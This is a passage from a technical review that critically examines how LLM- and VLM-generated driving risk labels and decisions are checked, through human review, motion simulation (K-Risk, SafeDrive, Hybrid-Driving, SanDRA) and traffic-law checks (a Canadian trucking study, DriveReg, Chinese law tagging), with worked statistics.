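Grading an action as suboptimal or unsafe also means applying written definitions, so the 31% is the most worrying result for driving labels. The comparison is limited because the participants were online workers who had a short tutorial, whereas Huang, Liu and colleagues trained their annotators. Every participant also saw suggestions, so they may have missed some errors because the task was difficult, not because the suggestions anchored them.

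Some of the results are relevant to how a review is organised. When participants had to supply the correct figure for every suggestion they rejected, they rejected fewer suggestions, both right and wrong. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants nor starting with three wrong suggestions in a row made a clear difference.

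*The LLM Effect* (2024) measured anchoring in experts who assigned topics to transcripts. They agreed with a language model 43.9% of the time when working alone and 71.5% of the time when they could see its suggestions. The increase may not all be error, because the suggestions may have drawn their attention to topics they had overlooked. But it shows that people can agree with a draft they see much more often than they would if they worked alone, and the figures for *nuReasoning* measure agreement with a visible draft.

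*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found anchoring among online workers on a deliberately ambiguous task, but leaves open whether specialists would resist it better. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) is more encouraging. Non-expert annotators corrected many of a model's suggestions, including 99 tweets that the model had classed as comments but the annotators marked as unrelated to the topic. The study concludes that the annotators seemed less prone to accept this kind of error. However, a count of corrections leaves out the errors that annotators accepted, which look the same as correct labels.

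### Road users missing from the draft

A reviewer checking a claim about a cyclist knows where to look, but has to search the whole scene to notice that the draft left a cyclist out. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) make this point about KITTI, where they found that at least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. Even the best automated methods they tested for finding label errors missed up to 66% of them.

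Penquitt and colleagues (2026) went over KITTI and Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes, in several rounds. Annotators saw the objects others had already marked and added any that were missing. Experts then searched a sample of the pictures for objects that were still unlabelled.

| Collection | Objects missing from original labels | Still missing after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% |
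| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The first KITTI figure overstates the original annotators' mistakes, because it includes objects in areas they had deliberately left unlabelled. Most of the missing objects were small, and only 961 of the 22,710 that the team added to KITTI were both at least 40 pixels high and easy to classify. Still, 961 clear omissions in 7,481 pictures is a lot for a collection that researchers have used for years, and the relabelling shows that people miss objects even when they search repeatedly.

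The experiment by Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues couldn't measure this kind of error, because it scored only objects that already had a box. Three of the researchers had to relabel the 97 pictures before scoring anyone. They removed 41 of the original 566 boxes and added 430, nearly all for cars that were partly hidden, small or at the edge of the picture.

### Designing the review

Asking people to judge a scene before they see the draft would remove most of these problems. It would also remove most of the savings from using a model, so it makes sense to do this for a random sample and review the rest in the usual way. The sample could go through these steps:

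1. Two reviewers separately watch the scene up to the moment of decision, without the draft or the later footage. Each lists the road users who matter and grades severity and urgency.
2. The organisers compare the two sets of answers to measure agreement between independent people.
3. The reviewers see the draft and may change their answers, but the organisers keep both versions. They can then count how often the draft corrected a person and how often it misled one.
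4. A third expert settles the remaining disagreements, without knowing which answer came from the model. The later footage can help to settle facts, such as whether an object was a pedestrian, but one harmless outcome doesn't prove that the scene was safe.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what short texts reveal about their writers, used a similar order. Annotators made their own judgements before seeing the model's answers, and an expert then settled the disagreements. The model had correctly identified several cases that people overlooked, so a draft can still be useful when reviewers see it only after judging for themselves. But the expert reviewed only disagreements, and a sample of the agreed cases needs checking too.

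Some compromises require less work. Having the model draft only the reasoning, as in *Safety4DM*, keeps reviewers from anchoring on a generated risk grade. Reviewers could also list the people and vehicles in a scene before opening the draft, which takes much less time than a full assessment and helps them catch the omissions that are hardest to notice afterwards. If experts still disagree, the dataset could record both grades instead of dropping the case, so that later users can see which scenes are ambiguous.

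### How many records to check

Suppose reviewers check 300 randomly chosen records and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. For any sample without errors, dividing 3 by the number of records checked gives approximately this upper limit.

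| Records checked | Errors found | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

*nuReasoning* has about 57,000 moments with decision and counterfactual labels, so an error rate of 1% would mean about 570 with a wrong label.

If 1% of the scenes a model calls safe are dangerous, the model can be missing a much larger share of all dangerous scenes. In an invented example, a model assesses 100,000 scenes. It calls 10,000 dangerous, of which 9,000 really are, and calls the other 90,000 safe. Reviewers who check only the warnings will find the 1,000 false alarms but no missed dangers. If they check 300 of the "safe" scenes and find nothing wrong, up to 1% of the "safe" scenes, or 900, could still be dangerous. The model would then have missed 900 of 9,900 dangerous scenes, or 9%. To show that the miss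 rate is below 1%, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 "safe" scenes and find no errors.

For this reason, review organisers should sample the scenes that the model called safe separately and heavily. They can concentrate on those where omissions are most likely, such as streets with parked vans, pictures taken in glare, and scenes in which another detector found a person whom the assessment doesn't mention. They will find more errors per hour of review this way, but the error rate in a targeted sample doesn't apply to the whole dataset, so they also need a random sample.

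The arithmetic assumes that reviewers notice every error in the records they check and that the records are independent. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught 77% of wrong-cell errors and 31% of errors that broke the definitions. If reviewers find no errors in 300 records, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.3% at the first detection rate and 3.2% at the second. *nuReasoning* has about three labelled moments per clip, so 300 records could come from only 100 clips. If a mistake in one moment usually recurs in the other two, the sample gives little more information than 100 independent records, and the true rate could be close to 3%.

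## Checks by motion calculation and simulation

A program can check all of a model's assessments, while people can review only a small share. One common check forecasts where each vehicle will be if the ego vehicle takes the recommended action, and rejects the action if two vehicles would overlap. In K-Risk, Huang and colleagues use this kind of forecast to find dangerous events in 20 collections of recorded traffic, to write warnings into the LLM's input, and to test the action the LLM chooses.

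### How K-Risk finds and grades danger

A program searches each collection in five steps:

1. It gives every frame a risk value, using a formula called the driver risk field, and keeps the top 10% of frames.
2. It looks for braking or acceleration of more than 3 m/s², and for lane changes at more than 75% of the collection's average sideways speed for lane changes.
3. It keeps a manoeuvre only if it brings a collision closer, for example by cutting the TTC to less than 5 s or the time headway to less than 2 s.
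4. It forecasts every path for the next two seconds, assuming constant acceleration and steering, and records a conflict if two paths overlap.
5. It cuts out an event that runs from 3 s before the most dangerous frame to 2 s after it.

The program then gives the event a row's grade if it meets any one of the conditions in that row. The shares cover the events with human drivers.

| Grade | Risk field | Braking or acceleration | Time | Share |
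|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Top 10% of frames | Over 3 m/s² | TTC under 5 s | 76.8% |
| High | Top 1% of frames | Over 5 m/s² | TTC under 3 s | 19.7% |
| Extreme | – | – | TTC under 2 s, or a forecast conflict within 2 s | 3.5% |

The risk-field limits are relative to each collection, so a frame from a quiet motorway can count as high risk even if the same risk value would be unremarkable in a collection from a crowded roundabout. The program also flags nothing until someone brakes hard or swerves, even if a distracted driver is rolling steadily towards a stationary queue and the time to collision is already very short.

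### The driver risk field

Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020) introduced this version of the field in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*. It represents the danger a driver perceives. Picture a ridge laid along the path the car would follow if the driver held the steering wheel still. The ridge is highest at the car and slopes down with distance ahead and to the sides. A program covers the scene with a grid, multiplies the height of the ridge at each point by a cost for whatever is there, and adds up the results:

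risk = sum of (cost × height) over all grid points

height = p(s − vt)² × exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

Here *s* is the distance along the path, *d* is the sideways distance from it, *v* is the car's speed, and *t* is how many seconds ahead the driver looks. The constant *p* sets how steep the ridge is. The ridge's width, σ, can grow with distance and with sharper steering. In K-Risk, trucks, buses, pedestrians and cyclists have a higher cost than cars.

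Speed has a large effect on the ridge's height. If *t* is 3 s, a car travelling at 10 m/s has a ridge 30 m long, and the height 15 m ahead of the car is (30 − 15)² × *p*, or 225*p*. At 20 m/s the ridge is 60 m long, and the height at the same point is (60 − 15)² × *p*, or 2,025*p*, nine times as much.

K-Risk uses a version of the field from *SafeDrive* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a system in which GPT-4 makes driving decisions. This version adds the risk from vehicles behind, using their own ridges, but for a vehicle ahead the formula uses only its position and type. Vehicle 113, which had almost stopped in front of ego vehicle 134, would have contributed the same risk if it had been driving at the ego vehicle's speed. Huang and colleagues list other vehicles' speeds among the inputs to the field, but in their formula only the speeds of vehicles behind affect the result. K-Risk therefore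 needs its separate TTC limits to account for the speeds of vehicles ahead.

The K-Risk and *SafeDrive* papers also print the formula differently from Kolekar and colleagues. For a turning car, *d* should be the point's distance from the centre of the turn minus the radius, but both later papers square the distance and the radius before subtracting. On a curve with a radius of 100 m and σ of 0.45 m, the height in the original formula falls to 8% of its central value 1 m to the side. In the later version, it is practically zero after 1 cm. This is probably a misprint, because an example from Zhou and colleagues gives substantial risk values to six surrounding vehicles, which can't all have been exactly on the ego vehicle's path.

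The evidence for the field itself comes from comparisons with human driving. Kolekar and colleagues set its parameters using one 25-year-old volunteer in a driving simulator, then compared the resulting speeds and lane positions with published studies of seven kinds of situation. For example, the model reproduced how drivers slow down in tight curves and move away from parked cars. This match is good evidence that the field resembles human caution, but it doesn't show how well the risk value predicts collisions.

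### Recalculating the example

Readers can check the TTC for vehicles 134 and 113 by hand from the published positions and speeds. The vehicles' centres are 14.51 m apart along the road, and the gap is closing at 7.08 − 0.03 = 7.05 m/s.

| Basis | Distance | TTC |
|---|---|---|
| Centre to centre | 14.51 m | 2.1 s |
| Bumper to bumper, if both cars are 4.5 m long | 10.01 m | 1.4 s |
| K-Risk record for vehicle 134 | – | 1.6 s |
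| K-Risk record for vehicle 113 | – | 1.45 s |

The recorded time to collision (TTC) of 1.45 s fits cars of ordinary length, but the recorded 1.6 s would require an average length of about 3.2 m, which is very short for a car. Including the ego vehicle's slight braking raises the bumper-to-bumper TTC only to about 1.5 s. None of these differences changes the right response, but they make a TTC just above or below a limit a weak basis for a grade.

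The LLM doesn't have to do this calculation, because the reminders in the scene description already give the TTC. A program writes them, using fixed rules for each vehicle's position and behaviour. The LLM must then choose one of five actions: keep going at the same speed, change to the left lane, change to the right lane, accelerate or decelerate. Here it chose to decelerate, as instructed in a reminder.

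The LLM's explanation confuses unsafe with illegal, a mistake that its choice of action alone doesn't reveal. The scene description lists a change to the left lane as legal, but the LLM concluded that moving left was "not allowed" after noting that a vehicle ahead in that lane had a TTC below 5 s. It also pointed out that another vehicle was alongside, which is a good safety reason to stay in lane, but neither vehicle makes the manoeuvre illegal. The LLM then called deceleration the only "safe and legal" choice. A model trained on this explanation could learn to describe dangerous actions as illegal.

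Huang and colleagues suggest using K-Risk to measure a rule-violation rate by comparing an LLM's answers with the listed legal manoeuvres, but they report no such rate. Comparing only the actions would miss the error in this example, because decelerating was legal. Finding it requires checking the explanation too.

### Testing the chosen action

After the LLM chooses, a simulator moves the vehicles forward for two seconds. If any two paths overlap, the program adds a description of the failure and the new state of the scene to the prompt, and the LLM tries again.

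The action "decelerate" doesn't specify how hard to brake, and Huang and colleagues don't give the rate the simulator uses. In the example, if the gap is 10.01 m and the ego vehicle brakes at once, it needs to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more to stop in time. At 2.3 m/s², it would still be 0.45 m short of vehicle 113 after two seconds, so the action would pass the test. The ego vehicle would then hit vehicle 113 about 0.2 s later, at 2 m/s. If the driver took 0.7 s to react, they would need to brake at about 5 m/s² to stop in time.

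Assuming constant acceleration also causes problems when a car stops. Vehicle 113 was moving at 0.03 m/s and braking at 5.17 m/s². If the simulator continued this deceleration, the car would start rolling backwards almost immediately and travel about 10 m in two seconds. The simulator may hold stopped cars at zero speed, but the published description doesn't mention this. It also doesn't explain how a constant steering angle can represent a lane change, in which the driver steers one way and then back.

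Huang and colleagues tested an LLM on 262 extreme-risk scenes, with three trials.

| Decision-maker | Collisions in 262 scenes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, as recorded | 14 | 5.34% |
| LLM, trial 1 | 12 | 4.58% |
| LLM, trial 2 | 7 | 2.67% |
| LLM, trial 3 | 5 | 1.91% |

The drop from 12 to 5 shows that some failed choices changed to ones that passed, but it is weak evidence that the LLM learned anything it could use elsewhere, because the trials used the same scenes. If only the failed scenes were run again, as the description suggests, choosing a different action at random would also have fixed some of them. If one of the four remaining actions was safe in each of the 12 scenes, random choices would fix three scenes on average, and five or more about 16% of the time. A fair test of learning would use the revised prompts on new scenes.

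An even simpler comparison would leave out the LLM and have a program run all five actions through the simulator, then pick any that passed. No other way of choosing among the five could produce fewer simulated collisions. Without this comparison, readers can't tell whether the last five failures were bad choices or scenes in which every action led to a collision.

The comparison with human drivers is also unfair. Huang and colleagues selected the 262 scenes, including 14 that ended in a recorded collision, so the 5.34% reflects their selection rather than how often drivers crash. The human drivers had one attempt and no failure report. Even in the first trial, the LLM's simulated collisions depended on a two-second forecast, whereas the recorded collisions actually happened.

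A recorded scene counts as extreme if the vehicles would collide within two seconds by continuing their current motion. Of the 262 extreme scenes, 248 ended without a collision, presumably because somebody braked or steered, so the steady-motion forecast mispredicted the outcome about 95% of the time. A fairer comparison would run the human driver's action and the LLM's action through the same simulator from the same moment.

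In the 262-scene test, the LLM may also have seen what happened after the most dangerous frame. When it writes K-Risk's risk analyses, it receives the two seconds after that frame, which can show how the driver responded. Huang and colleagues don't specify whether it received those later frames in the test.

### How much the warnings help

Huang and colleagues didn't repeat the test without the reminders, but Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison in *SafeDrive*. They ran GPT-4 with and without text about the risk from each vehicle, and counted a decision as safe if it didn't disrupt other traffic, for example by forcing another driver to brake suddenly.

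| Road type | Safe, GPT-4 alone | Safe, with risk text | Matched the human driver, GPT-4 alone | Matched, with risk text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections | 77% | 95% | 68% | 63% |
| Motorways | 77% | 100% | 70% | 61% |
| Roundabouts | 69% | 100% | 54% | 69% |

The risk text made GPT-4's decisions safer on all three road types but less like the human drivers' decisions on two of them. The extra caution may have been justified, or it may have included unnecessary braking. When Zhou and colleagues also gave GPT-4 examples of earlier decisions, it scored 100% for safety on every road type and matched the drivers' decisions about 85% of the time.

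These perfect scores may come from very few decisions. The roundabout percentages in the study match fractions of 26, such as 18 out of 26 for GPT-4 alone. If the sample was that small, the true rate of unsafe decisions could still be up to 11% even when a run had none. GPT-4 also took about 19 to 24 seconds per response, so it could not have helped in an event with a TTC of 1.6 s. Newer models may be much faster, but the simulation should include any delay, because the vehicle keeps moving while the model works.

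### What a two-second forecast misses

Lefèvre, Vasquez and Laugier (2014) say in *A survey on motion prediction and risk assessment for intelligent vehicles* that forecasts based only on physics are useful for less than a second ahead. Such forecasts can't anticipate a new manoeuvre. Huang and colleagues consider the assumption of constant acceleration and steering well tested over short periods, but another driver can do something different within two seconds.

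Suppose a car is waiting in a side road, 20 m ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 10 m/s. In a constant-motion forecast, the waiting car stays still, so keeping the same speed passes the check. If the waiting driver pulls out at 2.5 m/s², the car will have moved 5 m by the time the ego vehicle arrives, which could put it in the ego vehicle's path.

K-Risk is especially exposed to this error because the same motion assumptions help to select the events, write the reminders and check the answers. If the forecast misses the car in the side road, the event may never enter the dataset. If it does enter, the reminders won't include the danger, and the simulator won't flag an LLM answer that omits it. A check with different assumptions would be more likely to catch the mistake.

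The simulator can also reject a good action because the other vehicles don't react. In the recorded example, no car was following the ego vehicle. If one were 8 m behind at the same speed and the ego vehicle braked at 5 m/s², the simulator would report a collision after about 1.8 s, because the simulated follower never brakes. A driver who reacted within 0.7 s and braked equally hard would stop about 3 m short. The failure report could therefore lead the LLM to abandon the right response.

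Other simulators let traffic react to the scene. In *nuPlan-R* (2025), a benchmark for systems that plan a vehicle's path, a trained model updates the surrounding vehicles ten times a second. Such a model can also be wrong, so reactive traffic isn't necessarily better. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) found that reactive traffic lowered the ego vehicle's collision rate by more than 23% over the first second, compared with traffic that replayed its recorded movements. Over six seconds, an equal mix of reactive and replayed traffic gave the most reliable results.

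The test that Huang and colleagues call closed-loop mainly feeds failures back into the prompt. The vehicle doesn't have to make its next choice in the situation its last one created. *RealEngine* (2025), which simulates both traffic and camera images, found that driving scores fell when systems had to keep updating their decisions instead of planning a whole path at once. The systems usually avoided a stationary vehicle or one that braked suddenly, but they often failed when another driver changed lanes aggressively or crossed their path at an intersection. A forecast that assumes steady motion is least reliable in those situations.

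Needless braking can pass a collision check too. If an LLM hallucinates a pedestrian and recommends slowing down, the simulated vehicle slows down and hits nothing. K-Risk's 262 scenes were all dangerous, so the test can't measure how often the LLM would recommend needless braking in ordinary traffic.

A safe action also does not prove that the written reason is true, because the simulator receives only the number of the chosen action. K-Risk's expert review covered the explanations, but the simulation results add no evidence about them. One could test a reason by removing the vehicle it names from the scene and asking the LLM again. If the LLM still brakes hard after vehicle 113 is removed and the reminders are updated, vehicle 113 was probably not the reason.

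### Filtering the actions first

A program can also remove bad actions before the model chooses. Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *Hybrid-Driving*, presented this approach at the 2025 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They tested it with ChatGPT-3.5 in Highway-Env, a simple motorway simulator. The system makes each decision in four steps:

1. It divides the area around the ego vehicle into front, rear, left and right, and finds the shortest TTC in each. An empty area scores −1, a TTC of 4 s or more scores 0, and shorter times score from 1 to 4.
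2. It looks up similar scenes in a network built from about 100,000 frames of random driving. For each action, it averages the risk of the scenes that followed.
3. Hand-written rules remove actions that are impossible or clearly unreasonable.
4. The LLM receives the scene, the remaining actions and their risk values, and chooses one.

Wang and colleagues ran 40 rounds in each of three settings. Each round consisted of 30 decisions and counted as a success only if the vehicle had no collisions.

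| Setting | LLM alone | With risk values | With rules | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four lanes, density 2 | 7.5% | 17.5% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Five lanes, density 2.5 | 12.5% | 22.5% | 30.0% | 72.5% |
| Five lanes, density 3 | 7.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 45.0% |

The paper claims an improvement of at least 37.5% over the LLM alone. This figure is the gain in percentage points in the densest traffic, where the success rate rose sixfold, from 7.5% to 45.0%. But the vehicle still crashed in 22 of the 40 rounds there, and with so few rounds the true success rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 60%.

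The gains over the LLM alone are too large to be due to chance, and the combination worked better than either aid by itself. The advantage over DiLu, an earlier LLM system that stores driving experiences, is much less certain because it was only 7.5 to 10 percentage points, or three to four rounds out of 40.

Wang and colleagues didn't test the rules and risk values without the LLM. Comparing their system with a program that always chose the lowest-risk action left by the filter would show how much the LLM contributes. The program might do worse, because the risk values can be misleading. Each is a weighted average of the four areas, with weights of 0.3 each for the front and rear and 0.2 for each side. This formula can rank an imminent collision as safer than a scene with less urgent hazards. A vehicle less than a second from a collision ahead, with nothing else nearby, gets a risk of (0.3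 × 4) − 0.7 = 0.5, while a vehicle with a TTC between 3 and 4 s in every direction gets 1.0.

Wang and colleagues also report that their system had the lowest average risk by this formula. But they had given the LLM values from the same formula to guide its choices, so the collision counts are better evidence.

Filtering prevents the LLM from choosing a removed action, so it needs no retry for that error, but the LLM also can't correct the filter's mistakes. If a rule removes every lane change in dense traffic, the LLM can't move the car out of the way of a vehicle about to hit it from behind, even if the next lane has room.

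### Checking a range of possible movements

A more rigorous check considers many paths instead of one. In *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), an LLM ranks several pairs of actions, each combining a speed change with a lane choice. Starting with the best-ranked pair, a program calculates all the positions and speeds the ego vehicle could reach while carrying out the pair without hitting anything. If no such position and speed exist at some point before the end of the forecast, the program rejects the pair and tries the next. If every pair fails, or the LLM doesn't answer in time, the vehicle follows a prepared emergency plan.

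This method handles "decelerate" better than a simulator with one fixed braking rate, because it covers every rate the vehicle can achieve. An empty set shows that the vehicle can't carry out the action safely under the assumptions. A non-empty set is slightly weaker evidence that it can, because the calculation deliberately makes the set a little too large and a path planner still has to find a drivable route within it.

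Lin and colleagues tested the system both with the most likely movements of other road users and with sets of possible movements. In the side-road example, the set could include the waiting car pulling out, so the check could reject keeping the same speed. But the sets also restrict what the vehicle can do. If the program assumes that any pedestrian on the pavement might run into the road, it may only let the vehicle pass very slowly. Assuming that pedestrians always keep walking along the pavement avoids this restriction, but the program will then fail to anticipate a pedestrian running into the road to catch a bus.

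Both versions also need data on the road users present. K-Risk describes at most eight road users around the ego vehicle, and its simulator can move only those in the data. If a cyclist hidden behind a van is missing from the data, a motion check can approve a path that would hit her.

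## Checks against traffic law

A recommended action can pass every motion check and still be illegal. In the invented scene with the cyclist and the parked van, overtaking might be safe if the oncoming car were far enough away, but the solid centre line would still make it illegal. A legal check compares the action with the rules that apply there. The simplest version is a list of permitted manoeuvres, as in K-Risk. More ambitious systems start from the text of the law.

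### One yellow line, three provinces

Suppose a model advises a truck driver to move left, and the lane has a solid yellow line on its left side. A legal check has five steps:

1. Identify the jurisdiction, for example from GPS coordinates and a map.
2. Detect the facts that trigger a rule. Here they are the line's colour and pattern, its side of the lane, and whether the traffic beyond it is oncoming.
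3. Retrieve the text of the rule, or look up a version that somebody has already encoded for a computer.
4. Test the action. Moving left would cross the line.
5. Look for an exception, such as a lane closure that directs traffic across the line.

Jiang and colleagues recorded their trucking data on a freight route through Nova Scotia, New Brunswick, Quebec and Ontario. For a solid yellow line on the left, their software retrieves a different passage in each of three provinces. Quebec's Highway Safety Code forbids crossing a solid line, and New Brunswick's handbook forbids passing when the solid line is on the driver's side. The passage from Nova Scotia's handbook describes the line as the left edge of a divided highway.

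The passages differ partly because they cover different kinds of road. A yellow line can mark the left edge of a divided highway in Quebec too, so the province alone doesn't determine what the line means. In the published Nova Scotia example, the truck's lane has a solid yellow line on the left and a solid white line on the right, so it is the only lane in that direction. This is more typical of a two-way road, where the yellow line would separate the truck from oncoming traffic. The software may therefore have retrieved the wrong passage. This did no harm here, because the advice was to slow down for a curve and stay in lane.

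The second step can also fail because the software has no category for a marking on the road. The line detector in the truck study recognises five types: solid white, dashed white, solid yellow, double yellow and the markings of lanes for high-occupancy vehicles. It has no separate type for a dashed yellow line, which generally allows passing on Canadian two-way roads, or for a solid line beside a dashed one, where New Brunswick's rule depends on which line is nearer the driver.

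### Turning video into checked advice

Jiang and colleagues cut their recordings into 9,494 ten-second segments and processed each one in five steps:

1. A small VLM answers 19 fixed questions about the road, the surrounding vehicles and the weather. Fixed rules turn the answers into labels such as "close following". Other software adds the line types, the province, the speed and the speed limit.
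2. A forecasting program estimates which risks that are absent now will appear within the next 10 or 30 seconds.
3. A search program takes each detected fact that could involve a rule and retrieves the three most relevant passages from the province's traffic acts and driver handbooks.
4. A larger VLM, called the teacher, writes four candidate sets of answers. Each includes the main risk, a decision on steering and speed, and one sentence for the driver.
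5. A program checks the candidates. If all four fail, the teacher rewrites its answers once, with the reasons for the failure in front of it. If the rewrite fails too, the program discards the segment.

An answer passes only if its risk category follows from the labels and the forecast, and its decision avoids any action that the forecast rules out. It may cite only passages that the search retrieved. The spoken sentence must state the decision, add no other action and stay within 30 words.

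None of these tests compares the action with the law. The rules influence the advice only through the passages the teacher reads, and the teacher cited a passage in 26.1% of the records that passed. A citation also counts as valid if the passage was retrieved, even if it doesn't apply to the scene.

On the first attempt, 90.7% of segments passed. Another 2.4% passed after the rewrite, and the program discarded the remaining 6.9%, or about 650 segments. The 90.7% overstates the teacher's reliability, since only one of the four candidates had to pass. If the candidates passed or failed independently, a 45% pass rate for each would be enough to produce that figure. The discarded segments were probably harder than average, so the model later trained on the records had fewer difficult scenes to learn from.

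Jiang and colleagues tested a small vision-language model on truck recordings with known answers and found that asking it fixed questions worked better than asking it to describe the scene freely.

| | Fixed questions | Free description |
|---|---|---|
| Labels correctly found, on average | 63.1% | 53.6% |
| Roadside activity found | 53.8% | 7.7% |
| Closing gap found | 55.6% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 10.2% | 14.1% |

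The largest gains were for hazards that free descriptions tend to leave out. A direct question about the gap ahead, for example, at least requires an answer. But the fixed questions still missed 37% of the labels on average, and a missed label means no search for the corresponding rule.

### Passing the check while missing the danger

A smaller model, the student, was trained on the checked records and is compact enough to run in a truck. On 1,936 held-out segments, 94.6% of its outputs passed the consistency check, compared with 20.2% of the untuned teacher's.

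The check relies on the student model's own labels. Suppose a truck is too close to the car ahead, but the model omits the label "close following", reports no risk and recommends keeping the same speed. These answers are consistent with one another, so they pass unless the forecast rules out keeping the same speed.

Based on the published figures, many missed risks passed the check. The student's 15.4% miss rate works out to about 213 segments, but only about 105 segments failed the check. Even if every failed segment had a missed risk, at least about 108 segments with missed risks passed.

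The comparison with the teacher is also less impressive than it looks, because the student had trained on thousands of records that passed this check and had learned which labels lead to which risk category. The untuned teacher had a list of the labels and categories but had to work out the connections. When the same teacher received finished labels and had four attempts, it produced a passing answer for 90.7% of segments. However, the teacher missed 55.4% of the risks in the head-to-head test, so training taught the student more than the format.

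The student gave 153 false warnings, a false-alarm rate of 27.7%. In 103 of them, it advised no change of speed or lane, so most would have distracted the driver without causing needless braking.

### What 97.7% conformity means

Jiang and colleagues also had three annotators check the student's advisories against traffic law. Each judged 100 advisories from segments in which a traffic rule applied. An advisory failed if it conflicted with a rule or official guidance, or left out a clearly required action. Of the 300 advisories, 293 (97.7%) conformed, with a 95% confidence interval of 95.3% to 98.9%. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater because many segments came from the same trips. Quebec had three failures, Ontario two, and New Brunswick and Nova Scotia one each, which is too few to rank the provinces.

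In all seven failures, the student recommended keeping the same speed although its own labels named a reason to slow down:

| Hazard in the student's own labels | Failures |
|---|---|
| Work zone | 4 |
| Vehicle close ahead or cutting in | 2 |
| Sharp curve | 1 |

The automatic check missed these seven cases because it uses only the forecast to decide which actions to forbid, and the forecast covers risks that have not yet appeared. The check could forbid driving into a work zone that was likely to appear, but not into one already in view. A rule against maintaining speed when the labels name one of these hazards would have caught all seven, but it would also have caused needless slowing wherever a label was wrong.

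None of the seven failures came from a hazard that the student hadn't labelled, which is surprising for a model that missed so many risks. This may be because many of the 300 segments involved lane markings, where staying in lane is enough to conform. A program that always advised "ease off and keep your lane" would probably score very well too. Jiang and colleagues report no conformity figure for such a program or for the untuned teacher, so we can't tell from the 97.7% how much the retrieved rules helped.

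The annotators also ignored speeding when it was the only violation. In one of the study's examples, a truck in Quebec is traveling at 111 km/h where the limit is 100, and advice to continue at that speed could count as conforming.

All three annotators agreed on each of a further 32 advisories, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears. If 2.3% of advisories fail, a set of 32 has a 47% chance of containing no failures, and annotators who approved everything would then agree perfectly.

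### Asking a model to judge the action

The truck system uses traffic law mainly when producing its training data. It retrieves passages of the law again while driving, but no part of it determines whether an action is legal. *Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents DriveReg, which determines whether each candidate action is legal.

A vision-language model describes the camera images and writes a search query. A retrieval agent searches the local regulations for the five paragraphs closest in meaning to the query, drops any that are too dissimilar, and picks out the most relevant sentences. The sources include state laws, city rules, driver manuals and court cases. A reasoning agent based on GPT-4o then decides which rules apply and separates binding law from safety advice. It marks each action as legal or illegal and as safe or unsafe, and names the rules it used.

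Cai and colleagues wrote 360 text scenarios, 120 each for Boston, Los Angeles and Singapore. Sixty of them are hard cases, which involve unusual local rules or at least three rules at once. The table shows how often the judgements of individual actions matched the researchers' labels.

| System | Legality, normal cases | Legality, hard cases | Safety, normal cases | Safety, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
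| GPT-4o alone | 91% | 86% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-4o with retrieved rules | 93% | 95% | 97% | 90% |
| DriveReg | 98% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

The retrieved rules account for 9 of the 13 points gained on legality in the hard cases. They helped most with local rules that a model may not have learned, such as Boston's requirement to stay in the right lane except when passing or preparing to turn left.

DriveReg did less well on 140 real scenes with camera images. Its accuracy on legality was 94% in Boston, 95% in Los Angeles and 91% in Singapore, compared with 86%, 91% and 84% for GPT-4o alone. In these scenes, the VLM had to identify facts from the images that a written scenario would have stated. Cai and colleagues trace some of the errors to the VLM mistaking solid lines for broken ones, which can lead the system to approve an illegal lane change even when its legal reasoning is correct.

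The retrieval agent found every relevant rule in 20 out of 20 hard Boston cases, while three other search methods did so in 10 to 12. With so few cases, the agent's true failure rate could be as high as 14%. The researchers designed the normal scenarios to cover each section of the regulations, so the scenarios' wording may be closer to the law's than a VLM's description of a real street would be.

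One of the paper's examples is weaker than it seems, because a model that applied only the rule to stop at red would have given the same correct answer. DriveReg rejects a right turn on red in Singapore, and Cai and colleagues point out that such turns are often legal in the United States. But people in Singapore drive on the left, so a right turn there crosses oncoming traffic, as a left turn does in the United States.

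DriveReg classifies an action as safe only if it follows both traffic law and the safety advice. Under this definition, swerving across a solid line to avoid a child is unsafe. The system returns only actions that meet both conditions, and it returns nothing if no action does.

In a road trial in Los Angeles, DriveReg ran alongside a human driver without controlling the car. It took about two seconds per decision when it wrote out its reasoning and one second when it gave only the labels. The published examples are correct, but the paper doesn't report the number of decisions or errors.

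### Matching Chinese law to the scene

Searching by similar wording can retrieve the wrong law. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a work zone, where a search may return general speed limits instead of the work-zone rules. They describe both scenes and laws with a fixed set of 227 tags, such as "T-intersection". They divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and tagged each with the conditions under which it applies.

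A provision applies only if the scene has all of its tags. The language model Qwen3-8B then sorts the applicable provisions into duties and bans. Getting a model to tag each provision correctly is the hard part, and the researchers compared several methods.

| Method | Correct tags found | Assigned tags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 95.6% | 19.3% |
| Fine-tuned on tagged laws | 39.0% | 87.3% |
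| With definitions retrieved by similarity | 92.5% | 39.7% |
| With a short learned prompt for each tag | 95.3% | 76.3% |

The untrained model assigned far too many tags. When a provision mentioned traffic lights, for instance, the model often added "intersection" or "crosswalk". Extra tags make a provision apply less often. A provision about traffic lights with the extra tag "intersection" would not apply at a light in the middle of a block.

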